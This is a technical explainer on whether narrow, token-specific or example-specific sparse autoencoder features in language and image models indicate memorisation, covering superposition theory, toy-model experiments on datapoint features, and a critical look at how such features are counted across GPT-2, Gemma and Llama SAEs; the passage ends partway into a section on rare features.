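# Token-specific and example-specific sparse autoencoder features as signs of memorisation

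## What sparse autoencoder features are and why narrow ones suggest memorisation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It breaks that activity into many separate parts, called features. Many features fire on something a person can describe, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Some are much narrower and fire only on one word, one fixed string of text or one document from the training data. A feature this narrow resembles an entry in a lookup table, so it may be a sign that the larger network memorised the item instead of learning a rule that covers it. How strong this evidence is depends on how the SAE came to learn such features.

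A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central list is the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, producing numbers called neurons. It then multiplies these by a second matrix to get a vector of the original size.

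The idea that a language model contains something like a lookup table is older than SAEs. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) credits earlier work with identifying MLP layers as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the input ("the capital of France") retrieves a stored output ("Paris").

### Superposition

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because most neurons don't stand for just one thing. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

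The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. (Features here are the properties of the input that the model itself represents, which an SAE's features are an attempt to recover.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The number is 1 when only feature A is present, −1 when only feature B is present, and 0 when neither is. A readout that takes positive values as A and negative values as B is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout recovers about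 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas a purely linear readout never recovers more than half.

Superposition therefore works well for rare features, and each entry in a table of memorised items is used very rarely. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, observed that a model could memorise passages by using one neuron to detect each passage. That would waste neurons, but the detectors would suit superposition well, since no two of them would ever be active together. When they trained toy models on few examples, the models did store whole examples as directions. This gives some theoretical reason to expect narrow directions in a network that has memorised examples.

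### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be one activation vector, taken at one token position from the residual stream or an MLP layer. The SAE's encoder computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the pattern that the feature responds to, $b_d$ is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts from every activation, $b_i$ is the feature's own bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

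$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, of length one, is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that the feature adds when it fires. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of text:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any one token. The researcher sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$.

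The bias $b_i$ works as a threshold. For example, if $b_i$ is −2, a token whose activation matches the pattern with strength 3.2 gives the feature a value of 1.2, while a token with a match of 1.5 gives it zero. If the threshold is high enough, a feature can fire on only one token, even though related tokens partly match its pattern.

Two numbers describe the resulting dictionary of features. Its width is the number of features it holds, and its L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The researcher picks the width before training, so it is not a measure of how many features the model contains. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model at widths from 512 to 131,072. Shi and colleagues mention a later dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fire.

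Sparse autoencoder variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 variant, described above, tends to shrink the values $f_i$ because its penalty grows with them. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as a common choice in recent work. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalises L0 directly. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with 12,288 features and $k = 30$, so about one feature in 400 is active on a given token.

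### Memorised lookup and general algorithm

A memorised lookup stores a separate answer for each input, so no stored answer helps with any other input. A general algorithm applies one rule to many inputs, including inputs never seen in training.

Addition shows how memorising differs from learning a rule, and how hard the difference can be to see from a network's answers. *Learning to Execute* (2014), which trained a recurrent network to predict the output of short programs, pointed out that a network could memorise all the sums of two-digit numbers and then add longer numbers two digits at a time. For 4,738 + 1,586, the memorised sums would be 47 + 15 = 62 and 38 + 86 = 124. A network that drops the carry would answer 6,224 instead of the correct 6,324. When there is no carry between the pairs, memorised sums and a correct rule always give the same answer, so a network that relied on memory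 would score quite well. The paper suggested making the test data very different from the training data, but it had not done so, and it left open how far its own network relied on memory.

*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) replaced the correct answers in an arithmetic training set with random ones, so that a model could learn them only by memorisation. The model needed 1,000 passes through the data to reach 87.8% accuracy on the training set, far more than for real addition or multiplication, and its accuracy on held-out inputs never rose. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model had found a method for real arithmetic that was easier to learn than the individual answers.

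The boundary is less clean for language models. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writing about how models recall facts, define a pure memorisation task as one where earlier examples give no help with a new one beyond the base rates of the answers. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for does not tell you which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. They also point out that any neuron can be written as a lookup table over a finite set of inputs. A neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James and 1 on Aaron Judge can be written as a table with those entries, and a neuron that detects vertical edges in images can be written as a table too. But the edge detector also has a shorter description, which covers images outside the table. The fact that a component can be described as a lookup table is therefore no evidence that it memorises. The description is informative only if no more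 general one fits.

Many tasks involve both lookup and a general rule. English plurals mostly follow a rule, with exceptions such as "children" that a speaker has to remember. A model might well have a narrow feature for "child" that is part of a real lookup, along with a rule for nearly every other noun. The lookup and the rule may even share parts. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the circuits (the sets of components that carry out a computation) in models that had memorised noisy training examples, and found that the circuits for generalising appeared to be subsets of those for memorising. A claim of lookup therefore has to be about how a model gets a particular answer on particular inputs, not about the model as a whole.

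### Three kinds of narrow feature

A token-specific feature fires on one vocabulary item and its variants, whatever the surrounding text. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, call these single-token features and compare them to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. A related type, the token-in-context feature, fires on one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in physics.

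A string-specific feature fires at one place in one fixed sequence of tokens, for instance on a certain word of a standard software licence, and does not fire when the same word appears elsewhere. An example-specific feature fires on one training document or data point. It differs from a datapoint feature, which is a direction in the model itself that is dedicated to one training example, whether or not an SAE finds it.

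All of these narrow features suggest that the model looks the answer up, but token-specific features are weaker evidence of this than example-specific ones. A token-specific feature for "river" responds to one word, but it fires in every text that mentions a river, across very different contexts. Any computation also has to register which token it is reading before it can do anything else. Even a network that adds by rule has to represent that a digit is a 7. An example-specific feature is harder to explain this way, because a rule would normally apply to more than one document.

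Even there, a list of the texts on which a feature fires isn't enough to show that the model looks the answer up. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some statistical trace of the feature, and the highest is that an account built from features correctly predicts the model's behaviour in situations not used to build it. Claims higher up the scale need an intervention, such as ablation, which removes a feature's contribution from the activations and measures what changes. The list of texts supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, but the claim that the model looks the answer up is near the top.

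### Where the narrowness may originate

A narrow feature may come from the model's own computation. In that case, the model keeps a separate direction for this token, string or document, and later layers use that direction to produce the answer. We can correctly infer memorisation from the feature only in this case, and even then the later layers might be using the direction as input to a general rule.

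SAE features may also come from the statistics of the text. Bricken and colleagues warned that, because an SAE learns from activations alone, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training text that is irrelevant to what the network does. This is possible because the loss function above has no term for the model's output. Training also counts every token position equally, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes for its baseline SAEs, so a word that fills 5% of the positions supplies 5% of the terms in the average, however little the model uses it. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that many features in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mostly reflect such frequencies.

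A narrow feature can also come from the way the SAE fits the model's activations. Suppose the model stores two general features at right angles, one for the token "the" and one for physics text, and both are present with strength 1. An SAE can represent them with two features, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can use one feature that points along the diagonal between them and fires only when both are present. The reconstruction is just as good, and because the diagonal has length $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours a narrow feature for "the" in physics text, which the model itself doesn't have. Feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, and feature absorption, in which a narrow feature stops a general one from firing where it should, can also produce narow features that the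 model need not share. Good scores on the usual evaluations don't settle whether the model shares them, since Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several of those evaluations.

These sources can also act together. Because a software licence appears thousands of times on the web, a model has probably memorised it, and an SAE would probably dedicate a feature to it even if the model had not memorised it.

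### How much a narrow feature should count

Let $N$ be the observation that a feature is narrow, and $H$ the hypothesis that the model gets the answer in question by memorised lookup. Bayes' rule, in its form for odds, gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(\text{not } H \mid N)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(N \mid H)}{P(N \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is all that the observation contributes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that narrow features appear in 90% of cases with lookup and in 75% of cases without it. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so someone who gave lookup a 20% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) should now give it about 23%. In this case, finding narrow features is close to worthless as evidence for lookup, even though the hypothesis predicts them, because they are nearly as likely without it.

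Nobody has measured these two probabilities, but there is reason to suspect that their values weaken the inference from narrow features to memorisation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as candidates for reasoning and found that between 30% and 78% of them, varying by model, layer and dataset, depended heavily on a small set of tokens. This shows that dependence on a few tokens is not rare, though it does not show that the models were working by rule. Lookup can also occur without a readable narrow component. The Google DeepMind team isolated five MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, that reliably recalled the sports of 1,500 athletes, but could not fully explain how the layers did it. The team studied neurons rather than SAE features, but its result is still a reason to keep $P(N \mid H)$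 below 100%.

A useful test rarely gives a positive result when there is no lookup. Suppose an intervention gave a positive result in 60% of cases with lookup and 5% of cases without (these numbers are also invented). It would miss many real lookups, but a positive result would multiply the odds of lookup by 12, raising the same 20% probability to 75%. Finding many narrow features is a poor substitute for such a test. If ten features each multiplied the odds by 1.2 and were independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds by about six. But ten features from one SAE share a training text and a dictionary width, and either of those could have made all ten narrow.

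## How a network can store training examples as features

Henighan and colleagues suggested that superposition would let a model keep a detector for each memorised passage without giving each one its own neuron. When one detector is active, the others respond weakly because their directions overlap, but a threshold can filter out those responses. The team trained very small networks to test whether such datapoint features would form.

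### A network with two hidden numbers

The network takes a list $x$ of 10,000 numbers, compresses it to a vector $h$ of just two numbers, and tries to rebuild the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each of the 10,000 numbers in an example stands for one feature of an imagined input. The researchers set each number to zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise drew it at random between 0 and 1, so an example has about ten active features. They scaled every example to length one. They then trained the network for 50,000 steps to reduce the squared error on a fixed set of $T$ examples, using the whole set at each step.

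A network that generalises should assign its directions to individual features, since these recur in new inputs, but one that memorises can assign them to whole training examples. When $T$ was small, the networks memorised. The columns of $W$, which give the direction of each input feature, were scattered irregularly, while the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example.

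The polygon can store examples because they hardly overlap. Two examples with about ten active features out of 10,000 share a feature only about 1% of the time, so nearly all pairs are at right angles. Suppose all pairs are, and each example has its own corner at distance $r$ from the centre. When the input $x$ is one of the examples, $W^\top W x$ is a sum of all the stored examples, each multiplied by $r^2$ times the cosine of the angle between its corner and the input's corner. With five examples and $r^2 = 1.447$, the input example has a strength of 1.447, its two neighbours have 0.447, and the other two have negative strengths. The biases subtract 0.447 times each example's values, and the ReLU sets anything negative to zero, which leaves the input example at a strength of exactly 1 and the others at 0.

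With unlimited numerical precision, this method works for any number of examples at right angles to each other. But the polygon has to grow as adding examples narrows the angle between neighbouring corners. Five examples need a radius of about 1.2, and thirty need about 6.8.

Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the hidden space each example had to itself. For example $i$, with hidden vector $h_i$ and the same vector scaled to length one written $\hat{h}_i$, they defined its dimensionality as

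$$D_{X_i} = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all training examples, including $i$ itself. If every other example is at right angles to $i$ in the hidden space, the result is 1. On a polygon with $T$ corners at distance $r$, the numerator is $r^2$ and the denominator is

$$r^2 \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} \cos^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi j}{T}\right) = \frac{r^2 T}{2}$$

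so each example has dimensionality $2/T$. For a pentagon, the squared cosines are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095. They add up to 2.5, which gives each example 0.4 of a dimension. With $m$ hidden dimensions shared equally among $T$ examples, the figure is $m/T$. The same formula applied to the columns of $W$ gives the dimensionality of each feature, so the two sets of numbers show whether a network spends its space on examples or on features.

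### From stored examples to general features

In small datasets, the examples had the expected dimensionality of $2/T$ and the features had very little. In large datasets, five features had high dimensionality and formed a pentagon, while the network barely represented the other 9,995. Those other features still added enough to the denominator to keep each of the five below 0.4.

The network probably stored so few features partly because a feature's strength varies from one input to the next. A fixed bias can exactly cancel the overlap when every stored item has the same strength, as the scaled examples do, but not when the strength varies.

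The general solution also reconstructs very little of the input. Five of 10,000 equally common features carry about 0.05% of an input's squared length on average, so reconstructing them perfectly would barely improve on outputting all zeros. The setup therefore gives memorisation an unusually large advantage, and the dataset sizes at which the network stops memorising shouldn't be applied to real models.

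At dataset sizes between the small and large ones, neither pattern appeared clearly. The error on new examples rose as the dataset grew, then fell again. This is called double descent, and it is surprising because more data should normally reduce overfitting. The rise appeared in averages over four networks for each dataset size, and also in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed it, while longer training made it larger.

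Henighan and colleagues invited outside researchers to check the results and published their comments with the paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same three ranges of dataset size but with different boundaries. In his networks, the memorising range ended at about 100 examples instead of 700, and general features appeared from about 20,000 instead of 5,000. Neither side could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at Tübingen, used a tenth as many features and made each one more common. He found very similar arrangements of examples and features, and also saw double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers. The shift from storing examples to storing features is therefore well supported in small networks, but the exact dataset sizes at which it happens are not.

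Jermyn also looked for what sets the point at which general features appear. Changing how rare the features were moved this point, and in each case the networks learned general features once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. This makes sense because a feature that occurs only once always appears with the same other features, so nothing in the data separates it from the example as a whole. The pattern was less tidy in networks with more hidden dimensions. Changing the weight decay did not move the point, which counts against the idea that weight decay sets it by limiting the size of the polygon, and so the number of examples it can hold.

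Jermyn and two of the paper's authors changed the interpretation of the middle range in a later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). They trained with many different learning rates and found that much of the disorder came from runs that had failed to reach the best solution. Memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, where the general solution abruptly overtook it. If the features were as rare as in the original experiment, each had appeared about 500 times by then. Ten sightings therefore seems to be when ordinary training finds general features, not when they become the best way to fit the training set. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results in these notes as preliminary.

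Once the data grew past about 1,000 examples, the better-trained networks began to memorise clusters of related examples together, because too many examples had features in common to be stored exactly. A direction for a cluster fires on several examples because they share something, so it looks a little like a general feature even though it is part of a memorising solution. The number of examples on which a direction fires therefore doesn't by itself distinguish general features from memorisation.

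### When an example appears more than once

Real training data contain many duplicates, and Jermyn tested their effect. He trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, but included one of the examples five times. The network stored that example as its own direction, alongside four general features, in place of the fifth it would otherwise have learned. When several examples were repeated, each one displaced a general feature, and with more than five repeated examples, no general features remained. An example that appeared only two or three times had no such effect.

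A rough calculation explains the threshold. Let $N$ be the number of features, $S$ the probability that a feature is zero, and $R$ the number of times the example appears. A feature is active in $T(1-S)$ examples, so learning it helps that many times. The repeated example contains about $N(1-S)$ active features, so storing it helps with $RN(1-S)$ feature values in total. If all of these have similar strengths, memorising is the better choice when

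$$RN(1-S) > T(1-S), \quad \text{that is,} \quad R > \frac{T}{N}$$

In Jermyn's run, each feature was active about 30 times. Five copies of an example with ten active features give 50 feature values, which is more than 30. Three copies give exactly 30, and two give 20. When he varied the settings, the rule matched the results up to a constant factor (about 0.4) for larger values of $T/N$, but at low values the networks needed more repeats than it predicts. Some networks near the threshold stored the example during training and later lost it.

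Repetition also matters in language models, but less simply. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed the Pythia models through training and compared the frequent and rare sequences that they had memorised. Updates from other text tended to work against memorisation of the frequent sequences, which suggests that the models needed the repetition to avoid forgetting them. These updates worked against the rare sequences less, which is consistent with the models memorising them after only a few occurrences. Jermyn's rule does not cover such forgetting, because his network trained on the whole dataset at every step and so never had to retain an example while training on something else.

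### What the theory predicts of a real model

If a language model memorises in this way, some of its directions should respond to very specific situations, with nearly binary activations. A particular passage is either present or not, so its detector should be off almost everywhere and fire at about the same strength whenever the passage appears. Bricken and colleagues saw features that roughly fit this description on a standard phrase from software licences. General features should exist alongside such detectors, as they did in the run with a repeated example.

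Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, made a first attempt to find memorised examples in a network trained on real data. The network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had 512 hidden units. Since a memorised image probably activates some general features too, he looked for whichever direction $v$ best singles out each image:

$$D_i^* = \max_{v} \; \frac{(h_i^\top v)^2}{\sum_j (h_j^\top v)^2}$$

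The value is 1 if some direction responds to image $i$ and to no other. The average over all images can't exceed the number of hidden units divided by the number of images, which is about 0.009 for MNIST's standard training set of 60,000. Most images had similar values, but a few, which tended to be strange-looking digits, had values almost 100 times higher. Hobbhahn reproduced the result but found the measure tricky to compute well.

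Olah was tempted to believe the network had memorised these images, but called the evidence far from conclusive. A strange digit could produce unusual activations even in a network that had never trained on it. Comparing these images with equally strange ones held out of training would help show whether the network had memorised them.

Henighan and colleagues called their account of memorisation a naive theory and expected it to be overly simplistic. The theory also concerns directions in the model, which an SAE may fail to recover, and the SAE may itself memorise repeated data. The theory gives a reason to expect narrow features where a model uses lookup, but it doesn't predict how often an SAE will find equally narrow features where the model uses a rule.

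### Tests since 2025

The closest match to the theory comes from image generators. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a small network of this type with one hidden ReLU layer. They proved that, when the network has at least as many hidden units as training images and the images are well separated, one solution that training can settle into has the weights

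$$W = (r_1 x_1 \;\cdots\; r_n x_n \;\; 0 \;\cdots\; 0)$$

Each column of the weight matrix is a training image $x_i$ multiplied by a constant, so each image activates almost exactly one hidden unit. When the researchers trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured shared patterns instead. The researchers also proved that when a dataset contains duplicates, the network can have a mixed solution, with separate columns for the duplicated images and general columns for the rest. This is similar to Jermyn's result.

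Full-size image generators showed a related pattern. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, memorised images produced a few very large activations, while new images produced more even activity. A detector based only on this unevenness caught 96% of memorised images at a false alarm rate of 1%. This supports the prediction that memorised content produces concentrated activations, but it doesn't show that any unit responds to only one image. The proof assigns each image its own hidden unit, so it doesn't settle whether large models store examples in superposition.

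In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) looked for example-specific directions in a network's weights instead of its activations. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. They ranked the directions in each layer's weights by how strongly a small change along each one affects the output, averaged over the training examples. A direction that matters for only one example out of thousands should have a low average. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated accuracy on photographs from accuracy on noise.

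The same researchers tested whether the memorised examples were independent of one another, as entries in a lookup table would be. Removing the nine directions that mattered most for a single noise image reduced accuracy across the noise images to 75.6%, so these images shared some of their storage. In a second network, which had memorised wrong labels for ordinary photographs, the same procedure left accuracy on the mislabelled photographs at 99.8%. Noise images resemble one another more than photographs do, which may account for the difference. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks from different random starting points on the same random labels. The networks' predictions on new images differed, whereas those of networks that generalise tend to match. The memorised pairs therefore don't determine everything a memorising network does, and how it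 works remains unknown.

Some evidence from language models counts against the idea that each memorised passage has one detector. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which certain tokens near the start of a memorised passage acted as triggers. Each trigger carried information about some of the later tokens, and the model filled in the rest using its general knowledge of language. A model may well have a single direction for a short fixed phrase, but it seems to store a full paragraph across many triggers. An SAE trained on such a model might find features for several of the triggers but none for the whole paragraph.

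## How features specific to one token or example are identified

Calling a feature token-specific requires a rule for deciding when one token dominates its activations. Cho and colleagues wrote one and applied it to 3.9 million features from SAEs for six language models. Their data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and lists the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. Example-specific features are harder to identify, because any feature that fires very rarely can look specific to one document if the sample of text is small.

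### Gap ratio, purity and complete words

The rule uses a feature's 20 strongest activations. If $v_1$ is the largest and $v_2$ the second largest, the gap ratio is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 slots that hold the most common word. It ignores capital letters, and the team's code also groups inflected forms such as "rivers" with "river". A feature counts as token-specific if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its lexical purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a complete word. In practice, a token passes as a complete word if it has the marker for the start of a word, which is a leading space in GPT-2's vocabulary. This excludes "theless", the end of "nevertheless", but not " compan", a fragment that starts a word.

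Suppose a feature's strongest activation is 8.0, on " river", and its second strongest is 5.2, on " stream". Its gap ratio is (8.0 − 5.2) / 8.0 = 0.35. If 14 of the 20 slots contain a form of "river", its purity is 14 / 20 = 0.70, so the feature passes. If the activation on " stream" had been 6.0, the gap ratio would have been 0.25 and the feature would have failed, even though it fires on the same words.

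The gap ratio is harder to interpret when the top two slots hold the same token. If both hold " river", with activations of 8.0 and 7.9, the gap ratio is about 0.01, which reflects how much the response to " river" varies between contexts rather than how far " river" stands out from other words. A feature that responds equally to every " river" and to nothing else would fail the gap-ratio test, despite being completely token-specific. Using a different vocabulary item for each slot avoids this problem, but a purity of 0.6 then requires 12 different spellings or forms of one word.

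The definition fits both readings, and the paper's examples don't show which is right. One feature, for "follow", has a purity of 1.00 and a gap ratio of 0.40, so the gap must be between two forms or two occurrences of the same word. Seven of the eight examples have purities that can't come from a count out of 20, such as 0.81 and 0.64, so they were presumably calculated in some other way.

When Cho and colleagues modelled a random division of activation among 20 tokens, 1% of the gap ratios were above 0.77. Random patterns would therefore often pass a threshold of 0.3, although Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative. This leaves most of the filtering to the other two rules.

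### How the count depends on the thresholds

The number of token-specific features in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the thresholds, falling from 7,171 at the loosest setting in the paper's main comparison to 148 at the strictest. An appendix adds an even looser setting. The last column below shows each count as a fraction of the 294,912 features in all twelve SAEs, one per layer.

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Features | Share of all features |
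|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.40 | No | 12,847 | 4.36% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | No | 7,171 | 2.43% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 5,412 | 1.84% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | No | 4,227 | 1.43% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues report the 364 features as 1.48%, a figure they get by dividing a count from all twelve layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer. The 364 features are 0.12% of the features in all twelve layers, or about one in 800.

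The complete-word rule alone removes 91% of the features that pass the other two rules. A feature for "theless" is as specific as one for " river", so there is no obvious reason to exclude it from a study of memorisation. However, the stricter settings give cleaner features. The share of Neuronpedia's machine-written feature explanations that contain the top token rises from 41% at the loosest setting to 81% at the strictest.

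The count also depends on which export of the activations the team used. When they exported the activations again and applied the same thresholds to the top 5, 7 and 10 slots, they found 219, 171 and 164 features respectively. The count fell as the number of slots rose, so the higher count of 364 with 20 slots is probably due more to differences between the two exports than to the extra slots.

Another limitation is that 20 activations may be a tiny part of what a feature does. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 100 times on " river" and ten times on each of 90 other nouns, but most strongly on " river". All 20 slots could hold " river", even though 90% of the feature's activity is on other words. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They took every position where a feature fires and computed the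 entropy of the tokens there:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of firings that fall on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. The feature in the example has an entropy of 6.3 bits, about the same as one that fires equally often on 79 tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses a related score, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens.

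Features for word fragments call for more caution because they are more likely to be accidents of one training run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and checked whether each feature had a close match in the other runs. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of features that almost never recurred, but in only 11.3% of explanations of features that nearly always did. The recurring features included many for single words. However, the unstable features as a group covered similar directions in every run.

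### Comparing decoder vectors with token embeddings

Cho and colleagues' second detector compares each feature's decoder vector, rather than its activations, with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to vocabulary items before any processing. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The token with the highest cosine becomes the feature's target. The two highest cosines give a new gap ratio, which is 0.75 if they are 0.60 and 0.15, for example. The detector flags a feature if its gap ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2.

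This detector looks only at what a feature writes, so a feature it finds could write something close to the embedding of " river" and still fire on many other words. The team checked that every feature the detector found in one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, fired on its target at least once in 524,288 tokens, but this doesn't show that the features fire only on that target. Results from GPT-2 small are better evidence that the two detectors pick out similar features. Features that passed the activation-based rule had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their top token, against 0.39 for other features.

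The top 1% rule also caps the counts, since it can select no more than about 1% of an SAE's features. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, six of the eight SAEs with 16,384 features had between 0.92% and 0.99% of their features selected. Most of these SAEs were close to the maximum, so their similar counts are weak evidence for Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the SAE's activation function makes little difference at that layer. An SAE with 65,536 features had 654 token-specific ones, or 1.00%, so the rule would have hidden any larger effect of width.

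### Prevalence by layer, model, SAE family and width

In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 features are in layer 0 and 17 are in layer 1, with at most four in any later layer. According to the configuration on Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* page, the layer 0 SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, when the activation contains only the token's embedding and its position in the text. No feature in layer 0 can therefore respond to context. The other 24,245 features there failed the criteria because they respond to several tokens or to fragments, never fire, or miss one of the thresholds. The concentration in layer 0 is largely a result of where the SAE is placed.

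Gemma 2 2B doesn't have this concentration. In GemmaScope, Google's family of SAEs for its Gemma models, layer 0 has 82 token-specific features and layer 2 has 157, and no layer has more than 6% of the total. But these counts come from the decoder-based detector, while those for GPT-2 come from the activation-based one. The two models' layer numbers don't correspond either. *SLAM* (2026) notes that GemmaScope's residual-stream SAEs take the residual stream after a layer's MLP as input, so even layer 0 includes information from other positions.

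Token-specific features appear to become rarer in larger models. The activation-based rates are 1.48% for GPT-2 small, 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B, each again a count from all layers divided by one layer's width. The decoder-based detector gives a much smaller decline between the two Gemma 2 models. Here are its counts as a share of all features, added up across layers:

| Model | SAE family | Features found | Share of all features |
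|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 3,206 | 0.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 2,626 | 0.62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 4,574 | 0.56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 3,759 | 0.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 2,872 | 0.27% |

Cho and colleagues also report a steeper fall in layer 0, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%, but this series seems to mix results from the detectors. The 0.50% for Gemma 2 2B matches the 82 features that the decoder-based detector finds. The same detector finds 76 features in layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B, which would be 0.46%.

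The choice of detector matters most for LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and a related model. The activation-based detector finds almost nothing in these SAEs, because their gap ratios reach only 0.17 and the threshold is 0.3. Cho and colleagues attribute this to LlamaScope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the distribution of activations. The decoder-based detector finds 2,872 features in the same SAEs, and ablating one usually made the model less likely to predict the feature's token.

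The paper's main comparison, that token-specific features are 46 times as common in GemmaScope as in LlamaScope, uses the activation-based counts. It appears to depend on very few features. The 0.14% rate in Gemma 2 9B is 23 features out of 16,384, which is exactly 46 times the rate of one feature out of LlamaScope's 32,768. With the decoder-based detector, the difference is only twofold. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version for an ICLR 2026 workshop, covered 3.5 million features in five models and gave the same factor of 46, but for layer 0 alone. In the later paper, Cho and colleagues treat comparisons within a single model as stronger evidence, since the models also differ in their training data and vocabulary.

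Wider dictionaries produce more token-specific features for the same model. For GPT-2 small, the reported rate rose from 0.8% in SAEs four times as wide as the residual stream to 1.48% in SAEs 32 times as wide, roughly in proportion to $W^{0.3}$ for width $W$. The number of token-specific features is the rate multiplied by the width, so it grew roughly as $W^{1.3}$. If the team calculated both rates in the same way, the narrow SAEs had about 25 of these features and the wide ones about 364.

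### Why rare features look specific to one example

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that some features were active on nearly all inputs and many rarely fired. For the rare ones, what a researcher sees depends largely on the size of the sample.

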